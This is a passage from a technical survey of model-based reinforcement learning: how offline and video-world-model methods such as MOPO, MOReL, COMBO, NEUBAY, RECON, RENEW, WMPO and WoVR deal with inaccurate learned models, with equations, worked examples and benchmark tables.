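Researchers can rarely prove that a learned model is safe to train in, so they change the training loop. They lower the rewards or values of unfamiliar actions, collect real data where the model is inaccurate, correct the model with human judgments, or train it to support good decisions rather than to predict accurately. Most of these methods start their rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does.

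Much of the work concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, as Dreamer 4 did. Real failures therefore can't be used to correct the model during training. The usual test is D4RL, a collection of recordings, many from simulated bodies in MuJoCo. A D4RL score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

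In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took MBPO and changed the reward that the policy trains on to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be about that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with a grip it has often practised or with one it has never tried. The model predicts a reward of 6 for the familiar grip, with $u = 0.5$, and 9 for the unfamiliar one, with $u = 4$. Without a penalty, the robot learns the unfamiliar grip. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting $\lambda u$ reduces the scores to 5.5 and 5, so the robot learns the familiar grip. It makes this switch once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.86. If $u$ is an upper limit on the error, the familiar grip is worth at least 5.5 and the unfamiliar one at least 5, so the robot learns the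 grip with the higher guaranteed minimum. But the unfamiliar grip may well be worth the predicted 9, and then the penalty lowers the robot's reward by 3 points.

The same reasoning works for whole rollouts. With correct rewards, the return gap is

$$J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}) - J(\pi,\mathcal M) = \gamma \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(\hat s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s'_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the state the model predicts, $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that would really follow from the same imagined state and action, and $V^\pi$ is the real value of each. If the penalty is always at least as large as the discounted difference in value, the penalised imagined return cannot exceed the real return. The policy with the highest penalised return is then at least as good in reality as any other policy, minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The policy that made the recordings should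 have a small total penalty, since the model learned from its behaviour. In theory, then, MOPO should not do much worse than the recordings.

In practice, nobody has a $u$ with this guarantee. MOPO uses as $u$ the largest spread that any of its networks predicts for the next state. But this spread also grows when the environment itself is random, so MOPO penalises a model that correctly predicts the odds of a dice roll, even though it has no error.

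In the 2020 tests, MOPO's penalty raised the score on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets, and the average rose from 23.5 for plain MBPO to 36.7. The exception was a dataset that mixed expert and weaker play on the one-legged Hopper, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. A policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9 on the same dataset. MOPO also outperformed MBPO when the task changed. Trained on recordings of a simulated cheetah running, with a new reward for jumping, MOPO earned a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO. The best recorded attempt would have earned 1,809 under the new reward.

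### Ending the rollout

MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a hard cut-off. Their program compares the predictions $f_i(s,a)$ of four networks and computes the largest distance between any two of them:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert .$$

Above a chosen threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ there at every step.

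The return in this pessimistic model can exceed the real return only slightly, provided that the model is accurate in the region it treats as known. It can be far too low, however, for a good policy that leaves that region. If $T$ is the number of steps before the policy leaves and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the shortfall from this cause is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right].$$

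With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.90 for a policy that departs from the recordings after 10 steps and 0.007 for one that departs after 500. MOReL therefore undervalues good behaviour most when that behaviour departs from the recordings early.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with training in the same kind of model without the cut-off. Policies trained without it often did well at first, then got worse after a few hundred updates. MOReL's real return rose almost steadily, and its return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. On D4RL, MOReL scored an average of 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO.

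It is less clear which part of the design produced these results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state does not appear in the published code, and that the penalty for halting differs considerably between the code and the paper. The idea is still in use. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rollouts end when they enter an unreliable region, which is mathematically the same as moving to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. This discourages the policy from entering the region only if it could otherwise have expected positive rewards.

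### Lowering values instead of rewards

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argued that uncertainty estimates from neural networks are too unreliable to depend on. COMBO does without them and changes how the value function learns:

$$\min_Q\;\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

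The first term lowers values on imagined steps and raises them on recorded ones. The second term is the ordinary update, on a mixture of recorded and imagined data, towards a target $y$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

If $Q$ were a table, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a) = y - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$, $d$ and $d_f$ are the frequencies of the state and action in the imagined, recorded and mixed data. Take an action that makes up 2% of imagined steps and 0.5% of recorded ones. In an even mixture it makes up 1.25%, so its value falls by $1.2\beta$. An action that is equally common in both keeps its value. Because the reduction depends only on how often an action occurs, COMBO lowers the value of a new action whether the model's prediction about it is right or wrong.

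COMBO achieved the highest score on 9 of the 12 D4RL MuJoCo datasets in 2021. Its developers chose $\beta$ without real tests. They picked the setting with the lowest value of the first bracket, reasoning that it was the least likely to overrate unseen actions.

### How the early results held up

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, reimplemented ten offline methods in one code base and tested them on nine datasets. Three datasets came from standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks, and the other six included a robot hand twirling a pen, a kitchen and two mazes. On those six, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth or beat a policy that imitated the recorded behavior.

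The world models were only part of the cause. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's world model but trained the policy with a newer algorithm, the combination beat all three older methods on six of the nine datasets. The older settings also suited the locomotion tasks their developers had tuned them on.

Tuning is also a problem because researchers commonly train many policies with different settings, test them all in the real environment, and report the best. Although the policies don't learn from those tests, researchers use the results to choose among them, so a method described as "offline" still relies on real feedback.

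Even on locomotion, newer methods now outperform the originals. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores across 12 D4RL datasets of 70.3 for MOPO, 66.8 for COMBO and 83.6 for VIPO, the best cautious method in its comparison. These scores are not comparable with those from 2020 because both the datasets and the implementations have changed.

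### When caution blocks good behaviour

A penalty on unfamiliar actions discourages good ones as well as bad ones. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the training data come from it. The predictions of an ensemble of reward models vary about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough penalty on this disagreement, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

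Suppose an agent instead spends 10 of its 100 turns on the second machine, and that this is enough to tell which machine is better. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 times, while the cautious agent wins about 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, four fewer than the cautious agent. Experimenting looks excellent for slot machines, but less so for a robot that may be damaged by falling down the stairs on its first try.

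Behind this is a disagreement about what to maximise. If $\mathfrak M$ is the set of models consistent with the recordings, the cautious and the Bayesian goals are

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathfrak M} J(\pi, m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[J(\pi, m)\right].$$

The cautious goal is to perform well under the worst model in the set, while the Bayesian goal is to perform well on average across the models, weighted by their plausibility.

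Caution also depends on a usable measure of error, and disagreement between networks can be misleading. Ten networks trained on the ANYmal D recording, which contains no falls, might all predict that the robot stays upright even when it would fall, and the penalty would be close to zero. If networks disagreed about the light on a kitchen wall, a harmless action would look risky. Disagreement is still informative in many cases, and Ni and colleagues use it, but only to decide when to stop a rollout.

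NEUBAY trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the world. Each rollout uses one network throughout, whereas MBPO switches between networks at random from step to step. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from experience which version it is in and adapt. NEUBAY does not apply a penalty to rewards. A rollout stops when disagreement among the networks exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. The value function then estimates the remaining reward, so the policy is not penalized for stopping.

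These rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps, far longer than MBPO's and well beyond the safe horizon given by worst-case theory. Longer rollouts rely less on the value function, which tends to overrate unfamiliar actions. In a rollout of $H$ steps, the value function's estimate has weight $\gamma^H$ and predicted rewards make up the rest. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Longer rollouts also rely more on the world model, so they help only if the model stays accurate. NEUBAY uses layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside each network and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without this, predicted states in one test began to diverge after about ten steps.

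Ni and colleagues then added a MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY and varied its strength. The table gives average scores, excluding the Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (narrower recordings) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
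| Adroit (robot hand) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty lowered every average, but some individual tasks needed one. On medium-quality Hopper recordings, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Shorter rollouts lowered scores even more than strong penalties did. When rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement on recorded steps, the D4RL average fell to 22.5 because the value function greatly overestimated returns.

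NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on three. It did well when the recordings were poor or moderately varied. On medium-quality recordings with narrow coverage, it was among the best methods in only 3 of 15 cases, and across all the AntMaze tasks it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based rival. The case against caution is therefore good for poor recordings, where copying them gains little, but weak for recordings that show decent behaviour in a narrow range of situations. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing in the true environment, so the results did not come from recordings alone.

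### Sending the agent where the model needs repair

Caution has another drawback when an agent can still collect real data. A policy that avoids uncertain situations records few of them, so the model improves little there. The maze agents that never found the new shortcut had a similar problem.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, split the work between two policies. Their method, RECON, learns by imitation and has no task reward. Instead, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its score $D$ replaces the reward. With $U$ for the disagreement between networks, the main policy and the explorer receive

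$$r_{\text{main}} = D - 10\,U, \qquad r_{\text{explorer}} = D + 10\,U\,G .$$

$G$, between 0 and 1, measures whether the main policy could recover. At the end of an imagined exploration, the main policy takes over inside the model for a few steps. If the discriminator soon scores its behaviour about as highly as usual, $G$ is 0.5. A clearly higher score brings $G$ close to 1, and a clearly lower one brings it close to 0. For a state with $U = 0.01$, the main policy loses 0.1, while the explorer gains 0.09 if $G = 0.9$ and only 0.01 if $G = 0.1$. The explorer therefore looks for situations where the model is uncertain but the robot could recover, such as a slight stumble, and gains little from investigating a distant corner of the room.

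In a 500-step real episode, the explorer acts in 15 bursts of ten steps and the main policy acts the rest of the time. Both policies train in the same world model, and only the main policy runs after training.

CMIL, an earlier method, has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using the same demonstrations and the same number of real steps. With the explorer, success rose from 41% to 100% in PointMaze and from 30% to 70% in a task where a robot arm closes a tap. The return of a running walker rose from 421 to 594. Results hardly changed in two tasks, and success at pressing a handle fell slightly, from 75% to 70%. The model's error over 15 predicted steps on expert behaviour fell by between 7% and 38% in six of eight tasks and stayed almost the same in the other two.

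Because only data collection differs between the methods, this is good evidence that a cautious policy is a poor choice for gathering data. An explorer that sought uncertainty without considering whether it could recover did worse later in training, most clearly on the walker and PointMaze. The size of the gains is less certain, because each result averages three training runs and RECON closed the tap more often when its actions were delayed (85%) than when they weren't (70%), which suggests a lot of noise. All the tests were in simulation, where failing to recover from a stumble does no damage.

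### Repairing the model with human judgments

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses people's judgments of a world model's predictions to train the model itself. People can often see that a prediction is wrong, even in dangerous situations where real data may be impossible to collect. For example, almost anyone can tell that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, though few could demonstrate how to balance a walking robot.

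A person sees two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. If the person were instead asked which rollout does better at the task, they might choose one that reaches the goal by going through a wall, and the label would then reinforce the exploit.

The model treats its own probabilities as a prediction of that choice. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability it assigns to a sequence $\sigma$, then

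$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}} .$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it. It predicts that a person will prefer the realistic outcome, stopping, with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the person does prefer it, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through. If the two probabilities swapped, the prediction would become 0.75. Each preference label carries little information because it corrects only the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas a real observation shows what happens.

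In the experiments, the model needed about a million labels to learn small puzzle games from scratch with an error comparable to that from 1,000 real transitions, although on a sliding-tile puzzle the million labels gave a much lower error.

RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by starting from a trained model and collecting labels mostly for states where three networks disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes with a budget of 1,600 labels. The table gives the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

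| Maze size | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on random states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. The labels on random states probably overwrote transitions that the model already predicted correctly.

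Choosing questions by disagreement between networks did not always help. On two control tasks with continuous motion, randomly chosen questions gave lower errors than RENEW when each question compared two candidates (0.0004 against 0.0050 on one task and 15.1 against 18.6 on the other). Disagreement seems to be a noisier indicator of error on these tasks than in a maze, where a prediction puts the agent in either the right cell or the wrong one.

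In the tests of RENEW, a program stood in for human judges. It knew the true outcome and chose the closer prediction every time, while real people would make mistakes and miss small errors, such as slightly too little friction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but never trained a policy in the repaired models. A more accurate model can still produce worse policies, as the audit of ANYmal D found, so these results do not yet show that RENEW reduces exploitation.

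### Training the model for decisions

A world model usually learns to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, while the agent is judged by its return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this difference in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and tested its effect on a network that had learned the motion of a cart balancing a pole. They used an evolutionary search to change only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, so that an agent planning with it would earn less reward while predictions on held-out data stayed as good as before. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98, although the network's predictions had become slightly better by the usual measure.

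This was a deliberate attack, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Lambert and colleagues also compared 1,000 ordinary models of the cart and 2,400 of the Half Cheetah. Higher accuracy on expert behaviour tended to go with higher rewards, but accuracy across the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

One remedy gives training examples less weight the farther they are from an expert's path. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on data very close to that path did badly, because they had no data to help the agent return when it strayed.

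In 2020 Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver gave the idea of a model built for decisions an exact form, called value equivalence. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal V$. A model with rewards $\hat r$ and transitions $\hat P$ is value equivalent to the environment if

$$r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v = \hat r_\pi + \gamma \hat P_\pi v \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V .$$

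One step in the model has to lead to the same value as one step in reality, even if the predicted states are wrong.

Suppose a cup on a tilting tray slides left or right with equal probability, and the left side is worth 10 and the right side 0. A model that predicts the cup will stay in the middle, worth 5, is always wrong about the position but gives exactly the right average value. It can also be much simpler. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, similarly uses a model that learns to predict rewards, values and moves instead of the next board.

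But the equivalence covers only the chosen policies and value functions, and training changes both. If the policy learns to pick up cups from the middle of the tray, that position may become worth 8. The model then overestimates the action's value by 3 points, and the policy can exploit the error. Adding more policies and value functions to the two sets removes such errors but leaves fewer models that qualify, until only the true environment qualifies when the sets include all possible policies and value functions.

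Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from generated ones, the model learns to generate transitions that it classifies as real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. The method was competitive with earlier ones and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still describe how best to learn the model as an open question.

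Specialising a model also makes it harder to reuse for a new task. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

### What each approach needs from the real environment

The approaches differ in how much real experience they need and when they need it.

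| Approach | Real data at the start | Real contact during training | Main gap in grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, MOReL, COMBO | Recordings that include good behaviour | None for the policy, often some for choosing settings | Errors that the recordings give no sign of |
| NEUBAY | Recordings, even poor ones | As above, and the agent experiments once in use | Safety of those experiments |
| RECON | Expert demonstrations | Throughout, with 30% of steps in a full episode for exploration | Recovery judged inside the model |
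| RENEW | Recordings for the first model and valid starting states | None, but many human comparisons | Errors that people cannot see |
| Models trained for decisions | Transitions, and usually rewards | New data as the policy changes | Values that change during training |

Interacting with the real environment is easiest in a game and hardest on a physical robot, where developers may have to refresh a video model with new robot data as the policy improves. An offline method needs no such interaction during training, but its policy still has to be tested, and a few trials may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues trained policies on Hopper recordings, and some with a mediocre average return had a higher return in their best episode than the better policies did. When a selection program tried each candidate once, it became more likely to prefer one of these mediocre policies as it tried more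 candidates.

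## Robot policies trained inside video models

Since 2025, several research groups have used video generators as world models for robot arms. Vision-language-action policies learn to act from camera images, so they can use generated frames without being modified. But the setting is difficult because rollouts run for hundreds of frames, most recorded robot data show successes, and the generated frames are the only evidence of whether the robot has finished the task.

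### From camera frames to a policy update

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pipeline, which starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy that has learned a task by imitating human demonstrations.

1. The policy attempts the task 128 or 1,280 times in the real environment, and the researchers record every attempt, including the failures.
2. A video generator that already knows many other robot recordings trains further on these attempts. From the last four frames and the next eight actions, it generates the next eight frames.
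3. A reward model learns to recognise success from the same attempts. The final clips of successful attempts serve as positive examples, and earlier clips and clips of failures serve as negative ones.
4. The policy and the generator take turns, starting from one real image, until the imagined attempt is over. They repeat this several times from the same image to produce a group of attempts.
5. The reward model scans each attempt in clips of eight frames and assigns a reward of 1 if any clip looks like a success, and 0 otherwise.
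6. The program makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

The last step uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also trains language models. It needs no value function, because it compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

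If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the generator wrongly depicts one of the failures as a success, that attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29 and the two real successes drop to 1.29, so training reinforces the false success as much as the real ones. If all eight attempts get the same reward, WMPO discards the group because there is nothing to compare. Physical robots are badly suited to this algorithm because somebody would have to restore the same starting scene eight times.

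The imagined success rate is the share of imagined attempts that the reward model classifies as successful. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, it equals the imagined return, and subtracting the real success rate gives the return gap. Part of that gap can come from the reward model, which has to judge success from images because programs can rarely read an object's position directly from a video model. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked 163 papers that implement world models and found only six with an interface for reading object states or physical parameters while the model runs.

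WMPO's tests covered four fine manipulation tasks in a physics simulator, which stood in for the real environment. With 1,280 recorded attempts per task, the average success rate rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. GRPO run directly in the simulator with the same number of attempts reached 37.1%. The policy also learned to correct itself. When a square part jammed against the peg it was meant to slide onto, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the new one lifted the part, realigned it and tried again. On a physical robot, the success rate on a similar task rose from 53% to 70%, a difference of only five successes in 30 trials.

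### WoVR's three devices

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built on this pipeline but assumed that the video model would be wrong. They use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, such as a grasp that succeeds in the generated video when the real gripper would miss the object. WoVR uses three methods to counter it.

The first is an anchored context, which keeps compounding errors from slowly distorting the scene. WoVR's model always receives the real first frame of the attempt alongside four recent frames. The first frame fixes the scene's layout and appearance, and the recent ones carry the motion. During training, the researchers add a little noise to the recent frames but not to the first, so the model learns not to rely too much on its own output. Without the first frame, objects drifted or disappeared in long rollouts, and a standard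 measure of the distance between real and generated video rose from 73 to 124 over 512 frames.

WoVR's second technique is to start some rollouts shortly before the point where the original policy typically fails. If a robot tends to drop a piece of bread just above the toaster, the rollout starts with the bread almost there. Like MBPO's branched rollouts, these start from recorded states partway through the task, but MBPO picks its starting states at random, while WoVR uses one fixed time per task. WoVR's version of GRPO also divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so each step of a short rollout counts for more.

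The third technique is to update the world model with new recordings. Jiang and colleagues first train the model on attempts by the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then run the improved policy in the real environment, train the world model further on the new recordings, and continue training the policy in the updated model. One update is enough for their main experiments, so nobody has to supervise a robot while the policy trains.

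### Results at equal real-data budgets

The main test used LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. LIBERO's physics simulator again serves as the real environment. The original policy was trained on one demonstration of each task, and every method could then use 2,500 attempts in LIBERO for each suite of ten tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Suite | Original policy | GRPO directly in LIBERO | WMPO | WoVR |
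|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6 | 66.6 | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| Object | 36.4 | 45.2 | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 77.4 |
| Long | 13.8 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| Average | 40.5 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 69.5 |

On the Long suite, whose tasks take the most steps, WMPO gained nothing and WoVR raised success by 22 points. When the original policy had learned from all the available demonstrations, it started at 88.1%, which left less room to improve. WoVR raised success to 96.0%, WMPO to 92.4%, and direct training to 89.7%.

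Direct training does poorly here mostly because it gets so little data. GRPO discards each attempt after using it for an update, so 2,500 attempts allow few updates. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger starting policy directly in LIBERO, with true images and rewards, and it succeeded more than 98% of the time. Training in a video model therefore gets more from scarce real attempts, and it would probably lose its advantage if real attempts were plentiful.

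WoVR also improved policies on physical robots. On a Franka Panda arm picking up a banana, putting bread in a toaster and opening a drawer, successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90, compared with 58 for WMPO. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, successes on three other tasks rose from 14 to 26 out of 90, compared with 17 for WMPO. The lead over WMPO is unlikely to be chance on the Franka, but it could be chance on the Piper. Starting from a different policy, π0.5, WoVR raised the Piper's successes from 31 to 51, so the method works with more than one type of policy.

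A better policy doesn't prove that the world model is faithful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* that generated video might help a policy simply by showing it more varied images, even if the robot in the video doesn't respond correctly to the actions. To test this response, they replayed 1,750 action sequences in a physics simulator and compared the arm's true movements with the generated ones. All six video models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on non-expert actions, which a policy tries during training. The error in the arm's path, in a measure that combines position and rotation, grew by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres, which is enough to miss a cup handle.

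### When imagined success runs ahead of real success

Jiang and colleagues plotted imagined and real success rates during training on LIBERO. Before the refresh, the imagined rate can keep rising while the real one lags behind, which they attribute to distribution shift. After the refresh, the two curves align again. As in Kieto's battle-arena game, the imagined score alone did not show the gap.

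A refresh adds data, so the improvement might come from having more recordings rather than newer ones. To separate these effects, Jiang and colleagues trained variants of WoVR on different sets of attempts. The averages below cover the Spatial and Object suites.

| Variant | Attempts for the world model | Real success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no imagined training | – | 50.0 |
| No refresh | 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8 |
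| No refresh, more data | 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5 |
| Refresh, every rollout from the beginning | 1,500 from the original, 1,000 from the improved policy | 79.7 |
| Full WoVR | 1,500 from the original, 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5 |

Another 1,000 attempts by the old policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7. If each suite was tested with LIBERO's usual 500 attempts, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 1.7-point gain could be noise, but the five-point advantage of using the improved policy's attempts probably isn't. The table gives only one figure per variant, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

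Most of WoVR's lead over WMPO must come from changes other than the refresh. On these two suites, WMPO averaged 66.6%, while WoVR reached 77.5% without a refresh and with the same amount of data. The other changes include a larger and better video generator (about 5 billion parameters against 1.3 billion) and rollouts that start near critical moments.

In *HaWMPO*, a rival group (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran WoVR without the refresh and averaged 60.9% on Spatial, Goal and Object, compared with 80.8% for full WoVR in the original experiments. The missing refresh explains only part of the gap, because Jiang and colleagues' own unrefreshed version, with the smaller dataset, averaged 75.8% on Spatial and Object, while the rerun averaged 59.4%. The rerun stopped after 200 training steps and may have differed in other ways, so the headline figure still needs an independent replication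 of the full method.

HaWMPO itself adds a fourth device, related to the uncertainty penalties of offline reinforcement learning. A separate network looks at each generated clip and the actions behind it and estimates how badly the video departs from reality, as a score $H$ between 0 and 1. The reward then becomes

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $H = 0.4$, an apparent success earns 0.6 instead of 1, while a failure still earns 0. This discount raised the average to 63.7%, 2.8 points above the rerun of WoVR, but the researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each suite by comparing results. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains that making any such filter stricter excludes more situations that the model cannot predict but also discards more useful imagined experience.

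### Why failing actions look successful

A video model's errors are often skewed toward showing success when the robot's actions should lead to failure. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency "optimism bias" and measure it as the share of failing action sequences for which the generated video shows the task completed.

The likely cause is a shortage of failures in the training data, as with the walking robot's recording that contained no falls. If a gripper reaches for a cup in nearly every recording and nearly always ends up holding it, a model can predict the result from the first frame and pay little attention to the actions. Yang and colleagues express this as a product of two factors:

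$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene, actions}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene, actions}).$$

Suppose 98% of similar recordings end well, so the scene alone gives odds of 49 to 1 for success. The commanded grip is too weak, which favours failure by 10 to 1. The combined odds are still 4.9 to 1 for success, so the model will show the cup safely in the gripper about 83% of the time.

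Errors that favour failing actions are the dangerous kind described earlier. In GRPO, a mild bias of this kind reinforces some failing actions. With an extreme bias, every attempt in a group appears to succeed, so the policy learns nothing.

MiraBench takes actions that should succeed and spoils them in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. Vision-language models then check whether the generated video shows a failure, and they agree with human experts more than 85% of the time. The table shows seven of the 12 configurations tested.

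| Model | Tasks completed with correct actions (%) | Failures shown as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after further training on one robot | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training on one robot | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Happy Horse | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WAN 2.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |

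Further training on recordings dominated by successes made the smaller DreamDojo, a robot world model, much better at depicting correct actions and worse at depicting failing ones. The larger version was no better at depicting failures. WAN 2.1 has the highest score in the last column, but it also fails to complete many tasks that should succeed, so some of its "preserved" failures may be poor videos. The bottom three models take written instructions instead of motor commands, and a failure may be easier to depict from a sentence describing it than from a slightly wrong number in a motor command.

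The overall pattern is clear, with 9 of the 12 configurations turning at least half of the failures into successes, but the exact figures deserve some caution. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test of about 39 cases per model, so the smaller DreamDojo's drop would be from 19 preserved failures to 9. The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Before further training, that model completed only 14% of tasks with correct actions, yet it apparently showed success for half of the failing actions, which suggests that the two tests use different standards of success.

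### Repairing a model with failed replays

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, asked which data can correct an already released model. Their method, CureWM, starts with a successful demonstration, such as a robot carrying a cup to a plate. It keeps the first part of the action sequence and alters the rest to varying degrees, for instance by opening the gripper slightly too early. The robot or simulator executes every altered sequence to see whether it succeeds, because a small change may do no harm. The model then trains on the failures, the altered attempts that still succeeded, and the original data. Since the attempts start identically and end differently, the model can't predict the outcome from the scene alone.

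The main test used Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses actions and predicts how valuable their outcome will be. After extra training on ordinary data, it gave a value above 0.5 to 80% of failing sequences on LIBERO's Goal suite. After the same amount of training with CureWM, it did so for 30% to 43% of them across four runs. In the main run, the probability that a random successful sequence got a higher value than a random failing one rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.74.

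Xu and colleagues used a video model called Ctrl-World with a physical Franka arm and compared the last generated image with photographs of the real success and the real failure. Given failing actions in a cup task, the model trained only on successes generated an image closer to the success photograph in 27 of 30 cases. The repaired model did so in 10 of 30. Three people who did not know which model had made which video judged half of these cases, and they saw false successes in 8 of 15 videos from the unrepaired model and in none of the 15 from the repaired one.

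Xu and colleagues stress that a less optimistic model doesn't always predict better. On LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, the repaired model overrated only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.4% of successes, so it predicted failure for almost everything. Even on the Goal suite, the share of successes that the model misclassified as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Labelling every altered attempt a failure, including those that had succeeded, also reduced optimism, but it made the model undervalue successful actions.

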